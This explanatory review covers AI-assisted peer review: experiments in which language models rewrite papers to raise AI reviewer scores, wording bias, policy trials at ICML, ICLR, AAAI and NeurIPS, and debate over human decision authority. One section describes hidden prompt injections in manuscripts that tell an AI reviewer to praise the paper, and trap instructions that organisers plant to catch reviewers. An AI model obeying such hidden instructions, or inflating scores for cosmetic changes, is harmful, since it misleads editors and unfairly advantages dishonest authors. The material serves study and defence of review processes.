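Baumann and colleagues tested cosmetic rewriting, which means changing a paper's wording or presentation to raise its score without improving the research. They gave a language model the source files of 60 ICLR 2026 papers and an AI review of each, and had it rewrite each paper once without human involvement. They tested 24 combinations of two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4), three reviewing models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and four sets of instructions. Rewriting a paper cost about $0.25.

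Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the rise was significant in nearly every combination. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter, and the GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. The average rise is about as large as the usual variation between repeated reviews by one model, so an editor could not spot it in a single paper. However, it persisted across many papers, where random variation would cancel out.

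The rewritten papers also became more alike. The average embedding similarity between two papers' abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529, or 6.5%. It is unclear exactly which texts Baumann and colleagues compared, because 60 papers make only 1,770 pairs, but they report 6,903, the number that 118 texts would make.

Most of the edits were stylistic, such as adding hedging words ("may") and emphatic ones ("robust"). Some edits added interpretations that the experiments did not support, so style may not explain the whole gain.

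### Ten rounds of revision

Hatzel and colleagues ran a stricter test on their 984 ACL Rolling Review submissions. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper, edited it in response and reviewed the result, for ten rounds. The cosmetic setting prohibited substantive changes, the open setting neither prohibited nor encouraged them, and the dishonest setting allowed the model to do whatever would help the paper get accepted, including inventing evidence. For comparison, the model also scored the unedited papers repeatedly.

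| Setting | Score fell | No change | Score rose | Rose minus fell (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, scored again | 28.2% | 44.7% | 27.1% | −1.0 |
| Open editing | 25.3% | 44.1% | 30.6% | +5.3 |
| Dishonest editing | 28.5% | 35.9% | 35.6% | +7.1 |
| Cosmetic edits only | 22.4% | 41.7% | 36.0% | +13.6 |

The headline result, that scores rose for 36% of papers after revision, comes from the cosmetic setting. But 27% of scores rose without any changes to the text, so noise accounts for much of that 36%. The last column, calculated from the unrounded figures, is a fairer measure because it subtracts the papers whose scores fell.

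Over the whole sample, only cosmetic editing produced a gain that met the researchers' strict significance threshold (p < 0.001), and the gain was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. It was larger for rejected papers, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell.

Dishonest editing produced a significant gain only on rejected papers. The model rarely invented evidence even when permitted to, and almost always expanded the description of the methods instead. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards held it back, or that its additions made papers inconsistent, which the next review penalised. The percentages for this setting also fit a sample of 660 papers, not 984. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a determined human cheat would fare.

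The open setting closely followed Baumann and colleagues' method but left out instructions that could lead to more than cosmetic changes. It did not reproduce their gain of 0.45, so part of that gain may have come from added content. GPT-5.4 may also be a better rewriter than the smaller Qwen model. Hatzel and colleagues used one model as both editor and reviewer, which should make gaming easier, and did not test whether the gains carry over to another reviewer.

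### When a higher score means a better paper

A higher score is a sign of gaming if a careful expert who read both versions would think no better of the research. No human reviewers scored the rewritten papers in either experiment, so nobody knows how much of these gains was gaming. Hatzel and colleagues call for a study with human reviewers. Copy-editing does little for a paper's substance, but their model also reorganised papers, and a better order can help a reader follow the argument.

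The nearest thing to a human test suggests that rewriting can help. Zhao and colleagues had a system rewrite the text of machine learning papers, but not the tables, to raise a score designed to predict citations. Three people trained in machine learning compared each original with its revision without knowing which was which. At least two of the three preferred the revision for 287 of 364 papers (79%). However, the raters only chose the version they thought was of higher quality and did not write full reviews. Zhao and colleagues also cannot guarantee that the system left every technical claim intact.

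*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that rewording only the abstract raised AI ratings by roughly a point on a ten-point scale, even when the rewriter did not know which model would review the paper. Scores for soundness and significance also rose. Those increases are harder to explain as better writing, because a clearer abstract can earn a better mark for clarity but does not make the research sounder.

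Revision can also add real evidence. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, had an AI system revise 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected, over five rounds. The system could change code and run new experiments as well as rewrite text, for about $65 per paper. For the best version of each paper, the average score from the AI reviewer that guided the revisions rose by 1.16, from 5.37 to 6.53. The average score from an outside AI reviewer, whose reviews the system never saw, rose by 0.65. Some of the difference may come from changes that suit only the guiding reviewer, although the two reviewers may also use the scale differently.

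Counting only the best version exaggerates both gains. If repeated scores of an unchanged paper have a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of five averages about 0.58 above their mean, nearly as much as the whole gain in the outside reviewer's scores. The round-by-round averages avoid this problem, and they also rose under both reviewers. They rose much more when reviews guided the revision than when the system followed the same fixed instructions every round.

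Revision did not make weak ideas look strong, at least to this reviewer. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. Seventeen such objections remained in the final reviews, and fourteen of them cited specific earlier work. Vats and colleagues looked up the cited papers and found that all of them existed and supported the objections.

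An editor can use the same distinction. If the score rises after new experiments, the authors have earned it, provided the experiments hold up. If it rises while the results stay the same, the authors have improved the presentation at most.

### Confident and cautious wording

In October 2026, Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured how much wording affects AI reviews when a paper's content stays the same. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers in four ways: in English typical of native speakers, in English typical of non-native speakers, with confident claims, and with cautious claims. All versions were meant to be grammatical and suitable for publication. Six models reviewed each version separately.

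Whether the wording was native or non-native made no significant difference to any model's scores. To check that the test could detect a bias, the researchers told GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash to give weight to linguistic style. The three models then gave the native version the higher score 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the non-native one.

Confident wording did make a difference. The last two columns show how often a model scored only one of the two versions above 4.5, which the researchers treated as the acceptance threshold.

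| AI reviewer | Average score, confident | Average score, cautious | Only the confident version accepted | Only the cautious version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma3 27B | 7.2 | 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.0 | 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

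Wording moved GLM4.7's average score the most, by 0.8 points, but it shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts most consistently in one direction. Gemma3 and Qwen3 VL almost never changed their verdicts because they scored nearly every paper well above the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were also the closest to human scores on these papers, so good agreement with human scores in a test does not protect a venue from this effect.

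Most of the difference comes from lower scores for cautious writing. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, while only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The cautious versions were extreme, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words against 1.5 in the originals. An ordinary author would therefore gain little by sounding more confident, but an unusually cautious one could lose an acceptance.

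The content may also have changed. "The method improves accuracy" and "the method may improve accuracy" are different claims, and a reviewer who gives the weaker claim a lower mark is not necessarily biased.

### Human reviewers are swayed too

Style and prestige also influence human reviewers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues that found preliminary evidence that reviewers rate the same abstract lower when its English seems non-native. They also cite a study of the journal *Stroke*, where submissions from non-English-speaking countries were accepted less often even after adjustment for other factors. AI reviewers may be fairer than human ones on this point.

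King and Worthington list author characteristics among the known biases of human reviewers, and an author's institution, seniority and fame among those of AI reviewers. Removing authors' names helps with both, but not completely. Guo found that a model could sometimes name a paper's first author from the title alone.

The main difference between writing to please a human reviewer and writing to please an AI one is how widely a single tactic works. Baumann and colleagues argue that what persuades one human reviewer may not persuade the next, while a single rewriting method raised scores from several models. If a venue uses the same AI reviewer for every submission, authors can tailor their papers to that one reviewer.

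### Hidden instructions

Some authors have tried a cruder method, hiding text in the manuscript that tells an AI reviewer to praise the paper. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, examined 18 such manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. One author planned to withdraw the paper, and another defended the text as a test for reviewers who misuse AI. Lin rejects that defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests.

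Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that a published paper in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, since retracted by its publisher, also contained such an instruction. Retraction Watch also reports that Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, searched for hidden instructions and found one in a preprint. The publisher Taylor & Francis said a paper it retracted for this reason had breached editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

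Venues generally treat hidden instructions as misconduct. ICML's 2025 statement, which Willison (2025) quotes, compares them to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even if the rules forbid the reviewer to accept it. ICML 2026 rejects such papers without review, and South Korean guidelines ban the practice, as Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) notes. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) describes an author whose paper was desk-rejected although the conference's policies did not explicitly mention hidden text.

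Conference organisers also hide text in papers to catch reviewers who break rules on AI use, and ICML's statement calls this acceptable. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 desk-rejected 497 papers linked to 398 reviewers who had violated such rules. The organisers' hidden text can make it look as if a paper's authors planted it. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, a NeurIPS reviewer describes finding the same text in all four papers she had to review. The organisers told reviewers who noticed it not to penalise the papers.

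Screening finds some cases, but nobody knows how many it misses. The detection tool *PhantomLint* (2025) found hidden instructions in more preprints, including one apparently under review at ACL Rolling Review, and ICML's organisers found them in papers they had originally accepted for 2025. In Brown's case, the hidden text was in the preprint but not in the journal's version, so a check of the published article would have missed it. A venue should scan the exact file its reviewers receive. Even perfect screening for hidden text would not stop cosmetic rewriting, which is visible and, as Baumann and colleagues point out, breaks no conference's current rules.

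### What a venue can do

Venues can keep AI scores out of decisions, as AAAI-26 did by having its system write reports without scores. A rewrite that would raise an AI score by half a point then gains nothing directly. Wording can still affect the report. In Macharla Vasu and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers commented more favourably on a paper's methodology, theory and contribution when its claims sounded confident.

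**Varying the review models** makes it harder for authors to rehearse against them, but it is only a partial defence, because rewriting raised scores across several models and worked even when the reviewing model was unknown. Keeping the model secret would help, but Baumann and colleagues want venues to publish their models and prompts so that outsiders can audit them. A venue could keep both secret until it has made its decisions, then publish them.

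Before relying on an AI reviewer, a venue can check whether wording affects its scores by having it score a sample of papers and rewrites of them with the same content. The AI should score the originals twice, because more than half of the unedited papers in Hatzel and colleagues' test got a different score the second time. Only a shift larger than that noise is evidence of sensitivity to wording. The venue has to test the model it will deploy, since newer models may behave differently from those in these experiments. When authors resubmit a paper, the editor can also compare the old and new versions to see whether the results changed or only the text.

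**Human checks of central claims.** For the two or three claims on which acceptance depends, a human reviewer can find the experiment, table or proof behind each one and judge whether it supports the claim as worded. This would also catch unsupported interpretations like those that automatic rewriting added in Baumann and colleagues' experiment. These checks take an expert's time, so a venue short of reviewers could start with papers near the acceptance threshold, where half a point in the score matters most.

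## Placing the AI report in a live review process

A venue can use a language model at four points in its review process. It can give authors feedback before they submit, give reviewers feedback on their draft reviews, add a separate AI report to the human ones, or offer reviewers a tool to consult as they work. This choice determines who reads the output, and whether they read it before or after forming their own view of the paper.

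| Use of the AI | Who sees the output | When | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on a manuscript | Its authors | Before submission | ICML 2026 |
| Feedback on a draft review | The reviewer who wrote it | After the reviewer has formed a view | ICLR 2025 |
| Separate report | Chairs, reviewers and authors | After reviewers submit their own reviews, under the AAAI-27 rules | AAAI-26, AAAI-27 |
| Tool to consult | The reviewer who uses it | While the reviewer is forming a view | NeurIPS 2026 |

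### Feedback to authors before submission

In January 2026, authors planning to submit to ICML could send a draft to Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on Gemini models. It comments on a paper section by section, and only the authors see the comments. The tool processed about 4,500 papers, usually in half an hour or so each.

*Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) reports that 73.3% of the 869 authors who answered a survey found the feedback very or mostly helpful. Among authors whose papers included theory, 35.4% said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those whose papers included experiments, 31% said it had prompted them to run new ones. These two figures are more informative than the satisfaction scores because they describe work that authors did. But Google's researchers and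 the conference chairs were reporting on their own programme, there was no comparison group, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer.

STOC's *Experimental Program* offered authors in theoretical computer science a similar Gemini tool, tuned for mathematical rigour, in time for the 2026 conference. NeurIPS offered the Paper Assistant Tool in 2026 and kept it entirely separate from its review process, which makes it harder for authors to tailor their papers to the venue's own AI reviewer.

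Of the four uses, feedback to authors poses the least risk to the decision, because no reviewer or chair sees the output. For the same reason, it doesn't help reviewers or chairs do their work.

### Feedback to reviewers on their drafts

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of AI feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025, which received 11,603 submissions. The results later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2026). When a reviewer in the feedback group first submitted a review, an AI system checked each comment against a list of common problems. An hour later, it posted suggestions for the comments that had any of those problems. Reviewers knew that a language model had written the suggestions and could ignore them. The system commented only once and never changed a review itself. Over 20,000 reviews received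 feedback.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) adds that the revised reviews grew by about 80 words, that readers judged them more informative, and that reviewers engaged more with authors' replies.

AI feedback on a review poses little threat to independent judgment because the reviewer has already written an assessment. Since the system comments on the review, it is unlikely to give every reviewer of a paper the same new objections, but it also does little about flaws the reviewer has missed.

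The improvement in quality is less certain than the 27%. Reviewers who revise are probably more conscientious than those who don't, so a fair comparison is between everyone offered feedback and everyone not offered it. Readers also tend to rate longer reviews more highly. Kim, Deng and colleagues, who ran the ICML 2026 experiment described below, cite a NeurIPS 2022 study in which evaluators gave higher marks to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding anything useful.

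Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received the ICLR feedback. The reviewers saw gains in efficiency but worried about fairness and about who is accountable for a review that a model has influenced.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI-26 added a separate AI report to the human reviews of every paper in full review. Review ran from August to November 2025 in two phases. In Phase 1, each paper received at least two human reviews. A senior programme committee member, who oversees the reviewers of a batch of papers, and an area chair then decided whether the paper should continue to Phase 2. In Phase 2, papers received more human reviews and authors could reply.

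The AI report arrived in Phase 1. According to Biswas and colleagues, the system received each paper as a PDF and made a text version. It ran both versions through the five specialised stages described earlier, and each stage could use the results of those before it. The report was labelled and contained a synopsis, strengths, weaknesses and references, but no score or recommendation.

The organisers ran 30% of the papers through the main stages and inspected the output by hand before continuing. The finished reports then went through a second AI check, and a person reviewed its findings for problems such as ethical concerns or clues to the authors' identities. AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) also made senior committee members responsible for removing harmful content. The system produced all 22,977 reports in less than a day for under $1 each. OpenAI,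 a conference sponsor, donated the computing credits.

Senior committee members and area chairs could read the AI report when deciding which papers to reject in Phase 1. Authors whose papers were rejected at this stage had no chance to answer it, so a wrong criticism is most dangerous here. In the *Nature*-family study, 14% to 18% of the AI criticisms were wrong.

#### What the survey found

Biswas and colleagues asked authors and committee members to rate reviews on nine criteria by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. They received 5,834 responses. Respondents preferred the AI reviews on six criteria and the human reviews on three.

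| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Identified technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raised points the respondent had not considered | +0.61 |
| Suggested improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggested improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Was thorough | +0.48 |
| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | AI worse by 0.11 |
| Contained technical errors | AI worse by 0.22 |
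| Overemphasised minor issues | AI worse by 0.38 |

The table omits the sixth criterion on which the AI reviews did better. Biswas and colleagues do not state the size of that gap in their text.

The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance. The system also did worst on significance in the planted-error test. Other respondents complained about nitpicking and reports so long that they created extra work.

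Committee members saw the two kinds of review as complementary. Of those who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. While 13.8% said it changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, 55.6% said it did not.

The 13.8% who reported a change came from at most 1,434 responses, so they were about 200 people at most. The figure could mean that the reports added little, or that they mostly confirmed what committee members already thought. People may also fail to notice a report's influence on them. The survey did not establish whether the changes were improvements, so a higher figure would not necessarily have been better.

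#### What the survey could not show

People chose whether to answer, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented. The 2,009 responses about AI reviews covered at most 9% of the reports.

The pooled averages are hard to compare because authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and most of the rest came from committee members. Authors also preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps partly because human reviewers had scored their papers and the AI had not.

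The pilot's most serious limitation is that it had no control group. Every paper in full review received an AI report, so nobody knows how decisions would have differed without one. AAAI could have found out by withholding the report from a random sample of papers until after the decisions.

UT Austin's *Study Details* (2026) describes a follow-up at EMNLP 2026, a computational linguistics conference, that compares AI tools' reports for usefulness and factual accuracy. The comparison should help venues choose between systems, but it does not measure how they affect decisions.

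### A tool for reviewers to consult

NeurIPS 2026 is testing a chat tool inside its reviewing site. As NeurIPS describes the experiment, the organisers randomly assign each paper on a participating reviewer's list to one of three conditions:

- The reviewer works without AI assistance.
- The reviewer can talk to a language model, with minimal guidance on how to use it.
- The reviewer can talk to the same kind of tool, with more structured guidance.

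Both the reviewers and the papers' authors must consent. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing the condition. The organisers log everything reviewers type and everything the model returns, with identities removed.

This design fixes several weaknesses of earlier studies. One reviewer can work under different conditions on different papers, so differences between reviewers are less likely to distort the comparison. The logs record what reviewers did, which surveys cannot. But reviewers in the unassisted condition can still use a private chatbot, and people who consent to such an experiment may not be typical. NeurIPS had apparently published no results by early December 2026.

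A tool of this kind poses the greatest risk to reviewers' independence, because they use it while they are still deciding what they think. A chair would most need to know whether two reviewers who used the tool on the same paper share more criticisms than two who did not. The area chairs' ratings of individual reviews can't show this.

ACL Rolling Review has taken a similar step without running an experiment. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, it introduced a support tool called REVAS on a trial basis in May 2026, partly because reviewers were already using AI.

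### What two rules did at ICML 2026

ICML 2026 tested rules for how reviewers could use the language models they already had. ICML had surveyed past reviewers and found them about evenly divided on this use, so it adopted two policies. The conservative policy banned language models entirely, and the permissive policy allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own text. Authors could require the ban, and did so for 29.4% of main-track papers.

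Kim, Deng and colleagues randomly chose 10% of the remaining 16,877 papers to have only reviewers working under the ban. The other papers could have reviewers working under either policy.

| Outcome | Ban (1,686 papers) | Permissive policy (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
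| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The policy made almost no difference to decisions. The acceptance rate under the ban was between 1.7 percentage points lower and 2.7 points higher than under the permissive policy (rough 95% interval). Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy, and area chairs rated them slightly higher, but adjusting for length removed about half of that advantage.

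A second comparison randomised reviewers instead of papers, across 940 papers that each had at least one reviewer under each policy. Reviewers under the permissive policy wrote about 5.5% more, but their scores, confidence and quality ratings were almost the same.

These results should reassure a venue choosing between the two rules, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of using a language model, because many reviewers ignored their assigned rule. The text detector Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, and 35.4% among those assigned to the permissive policy. The choice of policy therefore changed how only about 13 reviews in 100 were written.

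A policy that changes AI use only slightly can have little effect on scores even if AI use itself has a larger one. In the comparison of 940 papers, the 95% interval for the policy's effect on scores was about −0.07 to +0.07 points. If the policy affected scores only through those 13 reviews in 100, the effect of AI involvement in a review would be about eight times larger and could be as much as half a point in either direction. Reviewers reported a much bigger difference in use (22.5% under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive policy), which would narrow the range to about a tenth of a point in either direction. Which range applies depends on what kind of use one counts, since a detector cannot pick up that a reviewer asked a model to explain a proof.

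Equal acceptance rates also don't show that the same papers would have been accepted, because two committees can each accept 27% of submissions and choose quite different ones.

### Undisclosed use and how venues detect it

The 22.5% figure comes from an anonymous survey that Kim, Deng and colleagues ran in July 2026, after the review process had ended. Of 732 reviewers who said they had worked under the ban, 165 admitted using a language model. Among 425 under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one prohibited use. For example, 16.2% had a model draft an outline or part of the review, and 14.8% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. Many respondents blamed their workload or said the boundary was unclear. One said a model had sometimes influenced them to change their final judgment.

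The organisers did not invite reviewers they had already caught, and reviewers with top ratings from the conference were overrepresented. Adjusting for the ratings barely changed the result.

Area chairs also used language models. ICML gave them no specific guidance, and 75 of the 160 who responded (46.9%) had used one for their duties. Of the 72 who described their use, nearly half used a model to combine the reviewers' opinions during the discussion. A model may therefore influence a decision even when humans wrote all the reviews.

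#### Three estimates of rule-breaking

To catch reviewers who broke the ban, ICML also hid instructions in the PDFs it gave to reviewers under the ban. The instructions told a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers picked the phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000, so the chance of a reviewer using both by accident was tiny. They then searched the reviews for the phrases and checked every match by hand.

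Agarwal and colleagues found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers, about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. ICML deleted the reviews and desk-rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. In tests before the deadline, the trap worked more than 80% of the time on most models. But it could catch only reviewers who gave a model the PDF and copied its output, and the method was public for almost the whole review period.

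Pangram gives a much higher estimate. It classed only 52.2% of reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, so nearly half appeared to be AI-generated or mixed. This probably overestimates rule-breaking. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classed human reviews as machine-written when a model had only polished them.

The estimates of 1.5%, 22.5% and 48% are hard to reconcile because they measure different things. The trap almost never flags an innocent reviewer, but it misses most AI use. A detector catches more but makes more mistakes. A survey depends on reviewers answering honestly, and it counts reviewers instead of reviews. A venue can safely punish people on evidence like the trap's, but it shouldn't treat the number caught as a measure of how common AI use is.

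ICLR 2026 did not ban language models, but reviewers had to disclose their use and take responsibility for the result (ICLR, 2025). The same company's detector classed 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. The reviewers also had a heavy load, with 18,054 people writing 76,139 reviews (ICLR, 2026).

#### Why a venue may have fewer independent judgments than it counts

A chair who receives three human reviews normally assumes that three people judged the paper independently. If two of the reviewers asked similar models for an assessment, the chair has something closer to two opinions and cannot tell.

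The calculation used earlier for panels of AI reviewers gives a rough estimate of the loss. With the correlations that Baumann and colleagues measured on 60 ICLR papers, three human scores are worth about 2.4 independent ones. That figure falls to about 2.3 if a model chose one of the three scores, about 2.0 if models chose two, and about 1.5 if they chose all three. The loss therefore comes mainly from papers on which several reviewers used AI.

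If each of a paper's four reviews had a 21% chance of being AI-generated, about a fifth of papers would have at least two AI-generated reviews. Baumann and colleagues counted 1,850 ICLR 2026 papers with at least two AI-generated reviews and at least two others. If a venue adds its own AI report to a paper with two AI-generated and two human reviews, it may think that only one of the five opinions comes from an AI, when three do.

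The calculation assumes that the model chose the score. A reviewer may instead have read the paper, reached a judgment and asked a model to write it up, and then the chair loses only the reviewer's own wording. The ICML experiment provides an indirect check on whether more AI use makes reviewers' scores more alike. If it did, papers' average scores should have varied more under the permissive policy, because reviewers' individual differences would cancel out less. They varied slightly less (a standard deviation of 0.72 against 0.74). This is mildly reassuring, but a habit of giving middling scores could hide the effect, and we can't tell from scores whether the reviewers made the same criticisms.

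### When to reveal the AI report

Reviewers who read an AI report first may check its points and stop there. The economist Gans (2026) argues in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* that an accurate AI report can therefore leave an editor knowing less. A human review is valuable for what it adds to the AI report. If two reviewers start from the same report, they may repeat its mistakes, investigate similar areas and miss the same things.

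An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a paper has ten flaws, and an AI reviewer and two human reviewers, working independently, each find four of them. The editor can expect the three reports to cover 10 × (1 − 0.6³), or about 7.8, of the flaws. If both humans instead read the AI report first, spend most of their time confirming its four points, and each find one of the other six flaws, the expected total falls to about 5.8. If only one of them reads it first and the other works alone, the expected total is 7.0.

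In this example, reading the report never helps a reviewer, so it is best to show it to neither. In practice it might help, for example by pointing to a suspicious equation that the reviewer then finds is part of a larger problem. Gans argues that giving the report to only one reviewer can then be the best policy, because it combines one assisted investigation with an independent one.

If reviewers already consult similar models on their own, withholding the official AI report does not keep their judgments independent. Gans finds that sharing the report can then be an improvement, provided it replaces some of the work reviewers would have given to private tools with similar errors. Even so, giving it to one reviewer may be better than giving it to both or neither.

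The usual compromise is to show reviewers the AI report only after they have submitted their own reviews, a rule AAAI has adopted for AAAI-27. Gans points out that reviewers may still change what they do if they know in advance which issues the report will cover. A reviewer who expects the AI to check the proofs may skip them, and then nobody will look for the errors the AI misses. A venue can reduce this risk by telling reviewers that they remain responsible for the whole paper, though it cannot easily check that they comply.

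Gans also suggests a test that doesn't require knowing how good the papers are. A journal randomly varies who receives the AI report and compares how much reviewers disagree under each arrangement. A drop in disagreement needs careful interpretation, because disagreement also falls when a report helps reviewers avoid careless mistakes. Comparing the criticisms as well as the scores would help, since fewer distinct valid criticisms per paper would be a clear loss.

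### Confidentiality and the current rules

Authors submit unpublished work in confidence, and a reviewer who pastes it into a public chatbot may expose it. *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools*, from the computer architecture conference ISCA, forbids reviewers to use such tools at all. It notes that even a draft review can reveal a paper's contents, and that reviewers are supposed to destroy their copies of papers afterwards, which nobody can enforce once a copy is in an AI tool. ICML's permissive policy allowed tools that don't train on users' data and that limit how long they keep it, though the organisers acknowledged that defining acceptable tools this way was an oversimplification.

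Papers are easier to keep confidential when the venue commissions the AI report, because one contract governs their use instead of thousands of private choices by reviewers. For AAAI-27, AAAI promises that it will keep papers confidential and that no one will use them to train models or for any purpose besides the reviews and summaries. Venues handle author consent differently. ICML let authors refuse reviewers who use language models, NeurIPS includes only papers whose authors agree, and AAAI's pilot covered every paper in full review.

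Opinion on official AI reports is divided. In the ICML survey, 53.9% of respondents supported some kind of pilot and 29.9% opposed one. The supporters included the 31.7% of respondents who wanted it to be optional for authors. Baumann and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* is the most systematic survey of rules on AI use in peer review. It covers 63 conferences on AI and related fields and 48 leading medical journals as of May 2026. Of the conferences, 32 allowed reviewers some use of AI, 13 prohibited it and 17 had no policy. Of the journals, 28 prohibited it and 18 allowed some use, but 15 of those 18 did not let reviewers upload the manuscript to an AI tool. Only AAAI and the journal *IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging* used AI reviewing themselves.

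| Venue | What reviewers may do with AI | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Improve the wording of a review | No uploads to systems that may share the paper |
| ICLR 2027 | Get limited help with writing | Disclose the use and submit the original self-written assessment |
| QIP 2027 (quantum information) | Use it as an assistant | Take responsibility, disclose the use, keep papers confidential |
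| Elsevier journals | Improve language and structure, search background literature | Use private tools, share nothing from the manuscript, disclose more than basic checks |
| ISCA 2026 | Nothing | Not applicable |

At AAAI-27, the AI report again has no rating or recommendation, and humans make all the decisions. Senior committee members also get AI summaries of the reviewers' discussions, a use AAAI had also announced for the first pilot. In its call for papers, AAAI promises two human reviews and one AI review in Phase 1, but AAAI (2026) says on its page about the process that each paper gets three reviewers. The call for papers is more specific, so it is the better guide to how many people will judge a paper. Human reviewers still may not use a language model to generate the content of a review. AAAI bases this policy on confidentiality and on each reviewer's responsibility for the text.

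ICLR 2027 tries to preserve reviewers' own judgment by asking for it separately. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers and area chairs who use a model to write or edit any part of a review to also submit their original assessment, in their own words, and their exchanges with the model. Senior area chairs and programme chairs can see this material, but authors can't. Using AI to write the original assessment counts as misrepresentation, and penalties include rejection of the reviewer's own papers. The original assessment is more useful to chairs than an AI detector's label because it lets them check whether the main objections were there before the model was involved, although a dishonest reviewer can still fake it.

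QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing* emphasizes the reviewer's responsibility more than particular tasks. Reviewers must read and evaluate the paper themselves and verify any AI analysis they rely on. This approach is easier to understand than a list of permitted uses, which many ICML reviewers found unclear, but it is no easier to enforce.

Publishers have been stricter than conferences about uploading manuscripts to AI tools. Under rules Elsevier updated in 2026, reviewers may use private AI tools to make a report clearer but may not paste in any part of the manuscript, and the assessment and recommendation must be their own (Panda, 2026, *Using AI in peer review with confidence*). Elsevier is also building AI into its own editorial systems, which could eventually let reviewers use a model on a manuscript without sending it to an outside tool.

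## Who should decide: the case for human ratification and the objections to it

At AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS, people still decide which papers to accept. If the reason for this rule is that AI reviewers make too many mistakes, it should end once they make fewer than people do. But if the reason is that authors deserve someone who can answer for the outcome, people should keep deciding however good the models become.

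### Four positions on authority

A cautious position treats AI output as advice and has people reach and sign their own judgments. AAAI works this way. UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a summary by researchers of their proposal for journals, would limit AI reviews to tasks a journal can validate, give authors a right to respond, and leave final judgments to human reviewers. The Directory of Open Access Journals recommends that journals disclose and validate their tools and have people check the results, according to slides from the library organisation EIFL. Others want less AI. Sansing (2026) explains in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews* that PREreview, a platform for reviewing preprints, expects people to author all reviews. Li calls expert review without the influence of AI essential to scientific publishing.

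Human ratification goes further by letting the AI system recommend an outcome for a person to examine and adopt. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) describes an extreme version of human oversight, in which models write every review and a human area chair studies only those reviews before deciding.

A third view is that the AI system should decide clear cases and people should handle the rest. *Let Papers Flow* (2026) argues for this in the most detail. Two conferences have already moved in this direction. At Agents4Science, only papers with high AI scores went to a human expert. Baumann and colleagues report that ICLR 2026 used language models to screen papers before review. They add that conferences rarely disclose such automation.

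Hardly anyone defends full automation with today's systems. The Google paper calls it plausible that AI review will one day be more consistent and precise than human review, which would allow a more automated process. *Scientific publication* instead describes a future in which every manuscript gets an AI review within minutes and journals are no longer mainly gatekeepers, which would leave few acceptance decisions to automate.

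### Someone has to answer for the decision

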